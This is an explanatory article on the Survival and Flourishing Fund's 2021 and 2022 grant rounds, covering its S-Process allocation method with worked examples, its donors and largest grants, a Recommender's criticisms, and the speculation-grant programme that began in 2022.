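# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds of 2021 and 2022

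## The fund and how it divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises donations to groups concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. It collects applications, has a changing group of advisers evaluate them, and publishes a list of recommended grants. A few wealthy donors supply the money, and most of it comes from the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. Many of the applicants work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Others work on feeding people after a global disaster, on new cities with their own laws, or on changing how scientists do research. In 2021 and 2022 SFF ran two rounds a year (2021-H1, 2021-H2, 2022-H1 and 2022-H2). The totals for these four rounds in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $37.4 million. SFF still operates on a larger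 scale, and expects donors to distribute $63.64 million in its main round of 2026 alone.

Tallinn co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype, where he was one of the first engineers. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Tallinn's early investment in the London company DeepMind first made him fear that superhuman AI might destroy the human race. He co-founded two institutes that study such threats, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. He told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, so the amount he could afford to give away rose and fell with its price.

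SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that supports university research on threats to humanity's survival. This money also came from Tallinn, whose donations BERI had been passing on to other charities. BERI wanted to hand that work to someone else, and Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at UC Berkeley who had co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it runs the applications and evaluations while donors decide where their money goes. But it also has a donor-advised fund in its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds the money and pays out grants on SFF's advice.

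Critch also helped develop the method for dividing the money, as did Oliver Habryka, who said in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he had built it in close collaboration with SFF. Both were among the six advisers in the first round, at the end of 2019, when the donors were Tallinn and SFF itself. That round used a spreadsheet for the calculations, according to the *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), and totaled $2.01 million. By 2021 an app had replaced the spreadsheet.

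### Six advisers, three meetings

SFF calls the method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". In each round, the Funders are the donors who provide the money, and the Recommenders are the advisers who evaluate the applications. Each of the 2021 rounds had six Recommenders.

The S-Process is similar to giving each of six advisers a sixth of the money to spend, with two refinements. The advisers spend in small alternating steps, on a computer, so that each one's choices take account of what the others have already funded. The Funders can also change how much money each adviser allocates and see how the grants would change. The "S" stands for "simulation", which refers to these trial runs.

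A round opened with a call for applications. For 2021-H1 the deadline was 13 March, with the money due in June; for 2021-H2 it was 23 August, with the money due at the end of November. SFF accepted late applications but told applicants that Recommenders did not have to read them. A faster route, the speculation grant, was introduced in 2022. Tallinn, the largest Funder, published a statement of the areas he most wanted to support.

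The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) required an applicant to supply an organisation chart, an anonymised list of salaries, a budget of a page or less, and a plan for improving humanity's prospects in one to three sentences. The applicant named a base sum that it was fairly confident of using and could also name a larger, "ambitious" one. It also stated the smallest grant worth making. If the process assigned $5,000 to an applicant whose minimum was $10,000, the $5,000 went to other applicants. An applicant could also set a maximum, and any money assigned above it went to other applicants.

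Tallinn also took the lead in choosing the Recommenders, with some input from the other Funders. In 2021-H2 he approached people he thought would do the job well, then chose the final group using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. He wanted varied outlooks and a mix of new and returning Recommenders.

The candidates looked through the list of applicants and declared their conflicts of interest, and the group voted on those conflicts at its first meeting. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant. The rule mattered because the field was small. Habryka, for example, was a Recommender in both 2021 rounds and also helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects and individuals and was itself a recipient in both rounds.

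After the first meeting, each Recommender quickly reviewed the applicants and entered provisional numbers. They then investigated further, with some calling applicants, and wrote notes for one another. The group voted on which discussions were most worth having and spent the second meeting on those. The software helped by showing where the Recommenders' numbers differed most. An optional extra meeting followed. The third meeting worked the same way as the second, but everyone's numbers locked at the end of it, so the Recommenders focused on applicants whose grants might still change.

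### Three numbers for each applicant

A Recommender did not propose a grant of a certain size. Instead he or she drew a curve, which SFF calls a marginal value function, stating how much good each further dollar to an applicant would do. Three numbers fixed the curve:

- the value of the first dollar, on any scale the Recommender liked;
- the last useful dollar, meaning the total beyond which more money would do no good;
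- the shape of the curve between those two points.

By default, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line. If the first dollar is worth *v* and the last useful dollar is the *m*-th, then once the applicant has *x* dollars the next one is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*m*). Halfway to the last useful dollar, the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. The third number could bend the line outwards, so value stayed high for longer and then dropped steeply, or inwards, so it dropped early.

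The list included a virtual organisation called "hold". Money that a Recommender assigned to "hold" went back to the Funders for future rounds. A Recommender could give "hold" a curve, as with any other entry, to show how good an applicant had to be for funding it now to be better than waiting.

The Funders also drew curves, but for Recommenders. After reading the notes and reviewing recordings of the discussions, a Funder set the value of the first dollar sent through each Recommender, the point at which further dollars through that person were worth nothing, and the shape of the curve in between. The program then allocated the budget $1,000 at a time. It assigned each $1,000 to the Recommender with the highest current value on the Funder's curves, then to the applicant with the highest current value on that Recommender's curves. It lowered the values to account for the money just spent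 before allocating the next $1,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described this as an algorithm that takes turns distributing recommendations from each Recommender.

A Funder's curves slope downwards, so even a favourite Recommender does not get the whole budget. In 2021-H2 the most influential Recommender directed about twice as much money to applicants as the least influential one, or about three times as much including money sent to hold. Recommenders entered their curves without knowing their own share, so their rankings had to make sense for both small and large budgets.

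### A worked example

In an invented round with two Recommenders and three applicants, the Funder's curves allot $300,000 to Recommender A and $100,000 to Recommender B. A values applicant X most, Y less, and Z not at all. B values only Z. All the curves are straight lines.

| Applicant | Backed by | Value of first dollar | Value reaches zero at | Grant | Value of last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
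| X | A | 1.0 | $400,000 | $250,000 | 0.375 |
| Y | A | 0.5 | $200,000 | $50,000 | 0.375 |
| Z | B | 0.8 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 0.4 |

A's first 200 turns all go to X. A values the first dollar to X at 1.0, and that value drops by 0.0025 with every $1,000. Once X has $200,000, its next dollar is worth 0.5, the same as Y's first dollar. Y's line falls at the same rate as X's, so A's remaining $100,000 splits evenly, and X finishes with $250,000 and Y with $50,000. The last dollar to X is worth 1 − 250/400 = 0.375, and the last dollar to Y is worth 0.5 × (1 − 50/200) = 0.375. Because these values are equal, moving a dollar from one to the other would do no more good by A's estimate.

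B spends their whole share on Z. A thinks Z is worthless, but A's opinion governs only A's share. If SFF had required both Recommenders to agree, nobody would have received anything, since no applicant in this example has two supporters. The *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) states that the system generally favours applicants that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over applicants that everyone likes, and that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender in 2021-H2, later criticised this feature among others.

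The program compares a Recommender's numbers only with that person's other numbers. B's 0.8 for Z is higher than A's 0.5 for Y, but this doesn't mean that Z is the stronger applicant. If B had written 8 or 0.08 for Z's first dollar, Z would still have received $100,000.

Hold changes the result. Suppose A believes that each dollar kept for a later round is worth 0.4. A now stops funding X at $240,000 and Y at $40,000, where the value of another dollar to each has fallen to 0.4, and the remaining $20,000 returns to the Funder.

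The alternating turns matter when two Recommenders like the same applicant. The example can be extended, without hold, to include a Recommender C, who has $100,000, values only X, and draws the same line for it as A does. A and C take turns giving to X until each has put in $100,000, which brings X to $200,000 and uses up C's money. A still has $200,000 and splits it evenly between X and Y as before, so X ends with $300,000 and Y with $100,000. C gave only to X, but half of C's $100,000 has in effect gone to Y, because C's support for X freed A to spend more on Y, A's second choice. In a real round, with six Recommenders and dozens of overlapping curves, the applicants a Recommender ends up funding can differ from that person's favourites, because others may have funded the favourites first.

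In both 2021 rounds, the Funders could adjust the computed grants at the end. They could also talk to Recommenders outside the process and make grants that had not been endorsed through it.

### What the published lists record

After each round SFF published a table with one row per grant, giving the Funder, the organisation, the amount, the receiving charity and a purpose, which is almost always "general support". The receiving charity is the legal recipient, and SFF's application form required it to have tax-exempt status in the United States or the foreign equivalent. Many projects had no such status, so an established charity took the money on their behalf. Totals by receiving charity therefore don't show how much was meant for each charity's own work. In 2021-H1 the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, is the receiving charity in two rows totalling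 $2.262 million, but one of those grants, for $1.055 million, was meant for the online forum LessWrong.

The tables do not show which Recommender backed which grant, what the curves looked like, which applicants got nothing, or how much money went to hold. Two of the six Recommenders in 2021-H1 stayed anonymous, as did three of the six in 2021-H2. In 2021-H1, any Recommender could also veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, which kept the grant out of the table even if the Funder still made it. The Recommenders of 2021-H2 unanimously agreed to give up this veto so that publishing a grant would not imply that each of them approved of it, and the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) has no veto clause.

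The rows in SFF's grant tables are recommendations. In both 2021 announcements, SFF warned that some grants might not happen if the Funders found them too difficult or slow to complete, and that it might add others later. In its current guidance to applicants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) states that it distributes no grants itself and generally does not track what grantees do afterwards. Its summary page nevertheless gives $9.756 million as the "total funding distributed" in 2021-H1, which is the sum of the 34 recommended grants in that round's table. The recommended grants in the 2021-H2 table likewise add up to the announced total of $9.609 million. Evidence of payment therefore has to come from the recipients. *July 2021*, a Long-Term Future Fund payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records the arrival of one large grant, $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, which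 matches the amount in the 2021-H1 table.

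## The two rounds of 2021: a larger budget and three funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $2.01 million in its first round, at the end of 2019, about $5.4 million over the two rounds of 2020, and $19.4 million in 2021. SFF lists each total beside its earlier estimate, and the estimates also rose sharply.

| Round | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $1–2 million | $2.01 million |
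| 2020-H1 | $0.8–1.5 million | $1.82 million |
| 2020-H2 | $2.5–3 million | $3.625 million |
| 2021-H1 | $9–10 million | $9.756 million |
| 2021-H2 | $8–12 million | $9.609 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) gave the larger budget as $9–10 million while applications were still open. SFF did not explain the increase, but the most likely reason is that Tallinn, who kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, had more to give.

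*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* also committed him to give, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network. The lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, so the minimum was $14.4 million. Tallinn reported giving $22 million across all channels in "endpoint grants", meaning grants to groups that do the work themselves. He conceded that $1.9 million of this had gone to funds that make further grants, and that some of it perhaps should not count. SFF's 2021 tables list $2.79 million from him for just two such funds, so his $22 million cannot include everything SFF recommended that year. He probably paid some of the second round's grants in 2022.

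Tallinn's pledge was based on the lowest price of ETH, so only a lasting rise increased what he owed. In April 2022 he said that the S-Process alone could not handle the sums he would owe if the price held. He had a large separate project under way and said he might later count it towards the pledge. By 2024 the lowest price was $2,100 and the minimum he had to give was $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports grants of $51 million.

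The rows of the two 2021 tables add up to $18.37 million from Tallinn (95% of the total), $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation, and $493,000 from Jed McCaleb, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar. In 2021-H1, McCaleb made seven grants of between $14,000 and $82,000, six of which topped up larger grants from Tallinn. In 2021-H2, he made one grant of $250,000 to a joint project of BERI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. Tallinn gave the same project $248,000.

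The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) listed only Tallinn and McCaleb as donors, so the foundation seems to have joined after it was published. The foundation's only grant went to Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong, and was larger than the $380,000 Tallinn gave them. The rest of the grant list would have looked much the same if Tallinn had been the only Funder.

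### The largest grants

Six recipients received 60% of the money in 2021-H1, and six received 63% in 2021-H2. Several of them are part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good.

| Round | Recipient | Amount | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-H1 | Center for Applied Rationality | $1,207,000 | Taught reasoning skills |
| 2021-H1 | LessWrong | $1,055,000 | Ran the online forum |
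| 2021-H1 | Alpenglow Group | $1,013,000 | Advised British policymakers on extreme risks; later renamed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| 2021-H1 | David Krueger's group, Cambridge | $1,000,000 | Researched AI safety |
| 2021-H1 | Andrew Critch at CHAI | $898,000 | Researched AI safety |
| 2021-H1 | Long-Term Future Fund | $675,000 | Made small grants, mostly to individuals |
| 2021-H2 | Long-Term Future Fund | $1,417,000 | As above |
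| 2021-H2 | Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 | Researched "s-risks", futures with suffering on a vast scale |
| 2021-H2 | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | $979,000 | Planned how to feed people after a nuclear war |
| 2021-H2 | Alpenglow Group | $885,000 | As above |
| 2021-H2 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 | Ran LessWrong and an office for people working on AI safety |
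| 2021-H2 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $699,000 | Made grants to build up the effective altruism movement |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund granted nearly the same amount in both rounds, but to fewer projects in the second. It funded 28 projects in 2021-H1, at an average of $348,000, and 17 in 2021-H2, at an average of $565,000. The smaller 2021-H1 projects included a website for learning mathematics, a cross-party group in the British parliament and an institute promoting charter cities. Six groups appear in both rounds, if Lightcone counts as the successor to LessWrong, and they received 55% of the 2021-H2 money. ALLFED's grant grew from $175,000 in the first round to $979,000 in the second.

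### Reasons for the second round's choices

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the six Recommenders in 2021-H2, described the round in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. He said he was not an effective altruist. He praised the other five Recommenders for their care and good faith but disagreed with many of the results.

Mowshowitz thought Alpenglow had a solid case that it was getting the right people heard by those in power, though he also thought SFF had paid more than its fair share. The Center on Long-Term Risk worried him because he considered concern about s-risks a bigger danger for now than s-risks themselves, but he came round after finding that it had a reasonable plan for limiting that danger. The grant to the EA Infrastructure Fund followed from a question he asked in a meeting. The answer persuaded another Recommender to fund it heavily, which Mowshowitz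 regretted.

The main argument for the Long-Term Future Fund was that it could use cheaper labour to find small projects that SFF had no time to evaluate. Bergal and colleagues list 18 grants, totalling $982,469, for the period in which Tallinn's first $675,000 arrived. One of them, for a summer school on science diplomacy, was only $1,571.

Mowshowitz at first wanted to stop others from funding Ought ($542,000), which was building research tools on the language model GPT-3. He feared that the tools would speed up the production of papers much more than the thinking behind them. Other Recommenders knew and trusted the people at Ought, and he dropped his objection but did not fund Ought himself. He was excited about the Topos Institute ($450,000), whose mathematicians worked on hard problems they thought central to AI safety. He was much less impressed by groups whose papers modelled AI development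 as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and called for regulation. He also gave nothing to the applicants who wanted to prevent nuclear war, because he could not see how raising awareness would make it less likely.

Some kinds of project did well in one round and badly in the next. In 2021-H1 Tallinn gave $291,000 to Generation Pledge, which asks heirs to promise part of their inheritance to charity. In 2021-H2 an applicant with a plan to approach heirs got nothing. Mowshowitz had called such plans pyramid schemes, but he believed the other Recommenders turned this one down because the expected return was too low. The Recommenders had partly changed between the rounds, and since a project needed only one enthusiastic Recommender, the results depended on who was serving.

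### More money than good applicants

Mowshowitz's broadest criticism was that the round had "Too Much Money". By his account, any one of the six, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of worthwhile applicants. They spent nearly all of it only because each found different applicants worthwhile. An applicant therefore had to convince someone that funding it was better than doing nothing, not that it was better than the other applicants. Its grant then depended heavily on how much it could plausibly spend.

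The published figures fit this account. SFF gave about as much as in the previous round, but to far fewer projects, and the total was well below the estimate's upper end of $12 million. The figures don't prove it, though, because the tables leave out the applicants who got nothing. The shortage was also partly due to too little searching. When Mowshowitz realised that he could invite applicants, he invited Emergent Ventures India, a programme of small grants to ambitious individuals, which received $115,000. He also looked for a prediction-market project, but nobody was ready to run one.

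Mowshowitz blamed the surplus mainly on cryptocurrency, which had made several donors in this field rich at once, and he guessed that some strong organisations had not applied because they did not need the money. The surplus did not last. *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024), written after he served again three years later, describes an "embarrassment of riches", with more than twice as many applications and higher average quality. Tallinn wrote in 2025 that SFF's funds were getting "ridiculously contested".

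### A reward for large requests

Mowshowitz advised applicants to ask for lots of money, and the arithmetic of the S-Process supports this advice. On the default straight-line curve, the first dollar is worth *v*, and the value of each additional dollar falls to zero at *m* dollars. The program stops funding an applicant when that value falls to a cut-off *c*, set by the competing applicants or by hold, so the grant is *m*(1 − *c*/*v*).

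If *c* stays the same, doubling *m* doubles the grant. Doubling *v* increases the grant by less if *v* was already more than one and a half times *c*. For example, with *c* at 0.5, an applicant whose first dollar is worth 1 gets half of *m*, and one whose first dollar is worth 2 gets three quarters of *m*. An applicant comfortably above the cut-off therefore gains more from being able to absorb twice as much money than from doubling the value of its first dollar.

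Mowshowitz gave the example of a group that could use $200,000 and had no plans beyond that. With *m* at $200,000 and the same cut-off, it would get $100,000. If it made up a story about how it would use another $200,000, a Recommender could set *m* at $400,000 and the group would get the full $200,000 it needed.

The Recommenders set *m* themselves and could ignore an inflated request. They could also bend the curve so that its value stayed high until the real limit. Mowshowitz considered an extreme bend a rather dishonest trick, and thought that in practice the adjustments fell far short. He regretted not giving more to Topos, which he attributed to the default curves and Topos's modest request.

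When Mowshowitz wrote, SFF was already planning to allow any downward-sloping curve. By 2024 Recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces, which let them value the first $100,000 highly and the rest at almost nothing. Mowshowitz found this much better. But many applicants were now asking for far more than they had ever spent, as he had advised, so he went through the list again to mark down oversized requests. He thought a large request probably still helped applicants slightly on average, though it had backfired with at least one Recommender.

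### Insiders and effective altruism

The Recommenders relied on impressions they already had, because these were quick to use and they had little else to go on. Applicants they knew, or whose friends they knew, had an advantage, and Mowshowitz thought effective altruism groups especially got the benefit of the doubt. SFF has no formal tie to the movement, but he wrote that most of the round's money went to organisations whose application titles had explicit effective altruism branding.

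The claim depends on what counts as branding. Those titles joined a project's name to that of the charity receiving the money, as in "Alpenglow@CEA" (CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism). Charities with "effective altruism" in their names received $4.81 million of the $9.609 million, about $5,500 more than half. Mowshowitz also counted Lightcone, which raises the share to 59%.

For some projects, though, the charity was only a host. These included Alpenglow and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was leaving the University of Oxford to become an independent non-profit. Without those two, the share is 35%, or 44% with Lightcone. So the claim is true if projects are counted by the names on the applications, but not on a stricter count of who did the work. Neither count measures how far the movement's ideas influenced the decisions. The only evidence on that is Mowshowitz's testimony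 that the other Recommenders, whatever they called themselves, thought largely in the movement's terms.

He also worried about funds giving to other funds, with "self-dealing and double-counting" along the way. The grants that Bergal and colleagues describe give some support to this. At least four of the 18, worth about $438,000 or 45% of the total, went to people or groups close to ones that SFF funded directly in the same year:

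- $177,000 to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as a non-profit;
- $150,000 to a visiting scholar at CHAI, with Critch as one of his advisers;
- $85,530 to a doctoral student of Krueger's;
- $25,000 to JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, which had a $200,000 grant in the 2021-H1 table.

The four grants had separate purposes, so they did not necessarily pay anyone twice for the same work. The case for funding the Long-Term Future Fund was that it could reach recipients SFF could not, but in this period much of its money went to recipients in or close to groups SFF already knew.

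Some outsiders did receive grants, including Topos, which applied late, and Emergent Ventures India, which had no standing in effective altruism. Mowshowitz also saw ALLFED as an outsider, and it received the third-largest grant of the round. But in 2024 he asked himself whether the process still favoured insiders and answered "Oh, hell yes". He did not know how to fix it.

### Little time to investigate

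Usually only one Recommender investigated an applicant, for a few hours, and many applicants were not investigated at all. Mowshowitz wrote that a number of six- and seven-figure grants had "remarkably little backing". He lost his notes on one applicant, PrivateARPA, and feared that he had wrongly rejected it based on other people's impressions. He could not practically have doubled his hours and guessed that most of the other Recommenders couldn't either, so he proposed hiring staff to check every applicant before the Recommenders began.

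ALLFED received more scrutiny than most applicants. The Recommenders asked whether it could grow, whether academics should take over its work, and whether its plans for cheap emergency food would work. Mowshowitz said they never looked into the food plans enough. They spent much of their time on a complaint about the honesty of ALLFED's estimate of the yearly probability of nuclear war.

As Mowshowitz understood it, ALLFED had averaged a range of estimates and applied the average to every future year. This is a mistake because each year of peace is evidence against the higher estimates. If 1% and 10% a year seem equally likely at the start, the average is 5.5%. After 30 years without a war, the 1% estimate is about 17 times as likely as the other, and the average falls to about 1.5%. The critics were most bothered that someone had pointed out the problem and ALLFED had not changed the number.

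ALLFED replied that its figure came from a published model of accidental nuclear war that already accounted for the peaceful years, so correcting for them again would count them twice. David Denkenberger of ALLFED then spent several hours on the phone with Mowshowitz. ALLFED later lowered its estimate and Mowshowitz said he was satisfied, but by then the round was over. His own calculation had supported a grant even without ALLFED's numbers, but he thought the dispute had probably made the grant smaller.

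Extra staff might have settled this sooner, but more time alone would not have if applications had also grown. In 2024, Mowshowitz had well over 100 applicants to consider and no more hours than before. He read most applications once and compared the work to blitz chess.

### The veto and conflicts of interest

Each applicant needed only one Recommender's support, and the others had little power to stop a grant they thought harmful. Mowshowitz objected that the process hardly distinguished between "this isn't that great" and "this is actively terrible". He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values. He also suggested first funding the applicants that most Recommenders would fund, so that nobody had to spend their own share on a common favourite. By 2024 the process included an artificial Recommender whose rankings averaged everyone else's, which gave broad approval some weight.

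The 2021-H1 veto on public endorsement could keep a grant out of the published table but could not block the grant itself, so the list for that round may be incomplete. In 2021-H2 Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to use the veto against the AI Objectives Institute ($485,000), the one funded group whose work he considered harmful on balance. He would also have vetoed two applicants that came close to getting money. Other Recommenders had similar concerns. The group gave up the veto because using it would hide a grant from the public, and keeping it unused would lead readers to take their silence for approval.

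Some Recommenders also worked for organisations that received money. In 2021-H1 Katja Grace was a Recommender, and AI Impacts, the research group she had founded, received $303,000 from the two Funders. Oliver Habryka led the LessWrong team and helped run the Long-Term Future Fund. Together these two received $1.73 million in that round and $2.3 million in 2021-H2, when LessWrong was part of Lightcone. These grants made up 21% of the money in 2021-H1 and 24% in 2021-H2. Under the conflict rule, the support for them had to come from other Recommenders.

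The rule could protect the process but also cost an applicant money. The group barred Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone because he wrote often on LessWrong and had a close friend on the team. He would gladly have funded it and believed his exclusion cost it a decent amount, but on reflection he thought the decision was right. Outsiders can check for such ties only among the Recommenders who agreed to be named.

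## Speculation grants begin in 2022

Applicants to SFF's half-yearly rounds waited months for their money. In 2022-H1, applications were due on 28 February, and SFF planned to pay out by the end of June. An organisation that ran short of money in March could apply late, with no guarantee that a Recommender would read its application, or wait for the next round, which was due to pay out by the end of November.

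In 2022, SFF and Tallinn added a faster way to fund applicants. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, they selected about 20 volunteers and gave each a budget for speculation grants, which one volunteer could approve alone before a grant round evaluated the applicant. SFF first called the volunteers Speculation Grantors and later Speculators. Their budgets totaled about $4 million, all from Tallinn. Critch and Habryka designed the process and its software.

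The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set the dates below in its *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* and *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022).

| Round | Request due | Most decisions by | Most early money by | Round's money by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-H1 | 21 February | 7 March | 7 April | End of June |
| 2022-H2 | 23 August | 7 September | 11 October | End of November |

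On this timetable, the early route saved about twelve weeks in the first round and seven in the second. The quickest grants could arrive a week after the request. Each Speculator who approved a grant could contribute at most $200,000 to it. Applicants still had to complete the full application, which the Recommenders evaluated afterwards.

Other donors were trying similar schemes. Asparouhova (2023) calls such schemes "scout programs" in *Early stage funding markets for science*, because the donor relies on individuals to find projects. The Hypothesis Fund, for example, gave each of its scouts, mostly biologists, $300,000 to allocate over a year. SFF's scouts typically had $200,000 each, and SFF used the S-Process to assess how well they had spent it.

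### How an early grant counts against the round

SFF subtracts an applicant's speculation grant from the amount recommended in the next round. If the speculation grant was *Y* dollars and the round recommends a total of *Z* dollars, the applicant receives a further *Z* − *Y* dollars, or nothing if *Y* is larger. Its total is therefore the larger of *Y* and *Z*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $1,000,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which had already received $400,000. Lightcone was due the remaining $600,000, so the early grant affected only when it got the money. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, had received $80,000 early. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) then recommended only $15,000 for it in 2022-H1. This was $65,000 less than Foresight had already received, so it was due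 nothing more and kept the $80,000.

SFF does not carry the difference forward to later rounds either. An early grant can therefore raise an applicant's total but never lower it, and when a Speculator is more generous than the Recommenders, Tallinn pays the difference. The one risk to applicants is that a poor evaluation afterwards can hurt their reputation.

### Impact futures

SFF also needed a way to give larger budgets to Speculators who chose well. For each speculation grant, it records an impact future, which later raises the Speculator's budget by an amount that depends on the S-Process's evaluation. The fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* explains the calculation with an invented Speculator, Alice, who starts with a budget of $200,000. This budget is an entry in a spreadsheet, and Alice never receives any money.

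Alice recommends $50,000 for the equally invented Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. After the next round, SFF runs the S-Process simulator again to evaluate the grant. The result depends on five quantities:

- The **first-dollar value** of a grant is what its dollars were worth compared with the most valuable dollar that Tallinn granted in the round. That best dollar counts as $1 and no other dollar counts as more. Alice's $50,000 grant has a first-dollar value of $33,000.
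- The **total first-dollar value** is the sum of these values for all the speculation grants under evaluation.
- The **settlement budget** is the amount that Tallinn chooses to put back into the Speculators' budgets.
- The **normaliser** is the settlement budget divided by the total first-dollar value. In the example it is 3.
- The **settlement value** is the grant's first-dollar value times the normaliser. Alice's is 3 × $33,000 = $99,000.

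Her new budget is $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

Each dollar of Alice's grant was worth 66 cents on average. With a normaliser of 3, any grant worth more than about 33 cents per dollar enlarges a Speculator's budget. With a normaliser of 1, Alice's grant would have left her with $183,000. The whole programme grows only if Tallinn's settlement budget is larger than the sum of the grants under evaluation. Once he sets that budget, Speculators compete for shares of it, because a higher value for one grant lowers the normaliser for all of them.

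If Alice is also a Recommender in the round, SFF removes her numbers before evaluating her grant. It also leaves the other Funders and the "hold" option out of the evaluation. Speculators who want bigger budgets have to guess what the Recommenders will value, without knowing who the Recommenders will be. SFF still lets them fund things that are unlikely to score well in the S-Process, but their later budgets will be smaller.

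This account of the formula dates from February 2025, and SFF describes it as non-binding. Parts of it are probably older. A comment on SFF's December 2022 announcement uses SFF's labels for the first-dollar value and the settlement budget, "fd_value" and "settlement_budget". Alice's $200,000 also matches the typical budget in 2022, which had risen to $400,000 by 2025. Details such as the $1 limit on each dollar's value may have changed between 2022 and 2025.

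### The first 24 grants

SFF's first published list of speculation grants has 24 grants to 20 recipients, totaling $1.705 million. The largest single grant was $250,000 to Silent Cry, Inc. With a limit of $200,000 per Speculator, it would have needed at least two Speculators. The Language Model Safety Fund received the most overall, $340,000 in two grants, and the Effective Institutions Project received $190,000 in three. PARPA, the applicant whose 2021 notes Mowshowitz had lost, received $110,000, and SFF recommended $200,000 for it in 2022-H2.

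SFF warned that these grants might not match its own long-term vision, since individuals had chosen them. The recipients included a cave exploration society, a foundation for modern agriculture and an AI safety researcher's laboratory at the University of Louisville.

Nine of the 20 recipients appear in the 2022-H1 table with their early grants marked.

| Recipient | Early grants (*Y*) | Recommendation (*Z*) | Still due |
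|---|---|---|---|
| Language Model Safety Fund | $340,000 | $582,000 | $242,000 |
| Convergent Research | $100,000 | $389,000 | $289,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $80,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| 1Day Sooner | $75,000 | $500,000 | $425,000 |
| Topos Institute | $50,000 | $397,000 | $347,000 |
| AddisCoder | $30,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Maine School of Science and Mathematics | $30,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Cave Exploration Society | $20,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
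| MISE Foundation, Ghana | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

The Recommenders recommended at least $240,000 more than the early grant for four of these recipients, and less than that grant for the other five.

Ten recipients, including Silent Cry and the Effective Institutions Project, appear in neither of the 2022 tables. They received $860,000, about half of the money on the list. The S-Process may have recommended nothing for them, or SFF may have left their recommendations out of the tables, which it says contain only "most" of the endorsed recommendations.

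### Scott Aaronson's $200,000

Tallinn offered one of the first budgets, $200,000, to the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In January 2022 Aaronson gave readers of his blog a week to suggest charities, in a post titled *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (Aaronson, 2022). A pitch could be a single paragraph, in a public comment or a private email. If he liked it, he would commit part of his budget, provided the charity then applied formally to SFF and no other Speculator funded it first.

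Aaronson wanted to fund small charities that few people knew about. His interests included gifted education, endangered species, neglected approaches to climate change and cheap ways to prevent pandemics. He did not plan to fund work on AI risk, because others at SFF already covered it well and he expected to have no advantage there. He also left out quantum computing, his own field, which already had plenty of money.

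One reply came from Alex Altair, a former pupil of the Maine School of Science and Mathematics, a state boarding school with about 130 students. He wrote that the school had changed the course of his life and had recently celebrated beating a $12,000 fundraising goal. Aaronson called this an "exceedingly tempting pitch", and the school got $30,000.

Aaronson received about 20 proposals and chose nine groups, all of them teaching mathematics or science to students below university level. He explained in a later post, *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!*, that he knew something about this area and wanted to make a public statement for a cause he considered short of money and unfairly attacked. Eight education grants on SFF's list fit his description and total $190,000, so the ninth group presumably received the remaining $10,000. The largest, $57,000,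 went to the foundation behind Canada/USA Mathcamp, a summer programme that Aaronson had supported before.

The Recommenders valued these choices much less than he did. AddisCoder, the Maine school and the MISE Foundation had received $70,000 between them. The S-Process recommended $5,000 for each, which was less than they already had, so the recommendations did not change what they were paid. For the Language Model Safety Fund, the Recommenders endorsed the whole $340,000 and added $242,000. The Speculators who funded it probably gained budget and Aaronson probably lost some, but SFF did not publish the settlement values. The size of a recommendation is only a rough guide to those values, because it depends partly on how much money an applicant can use.

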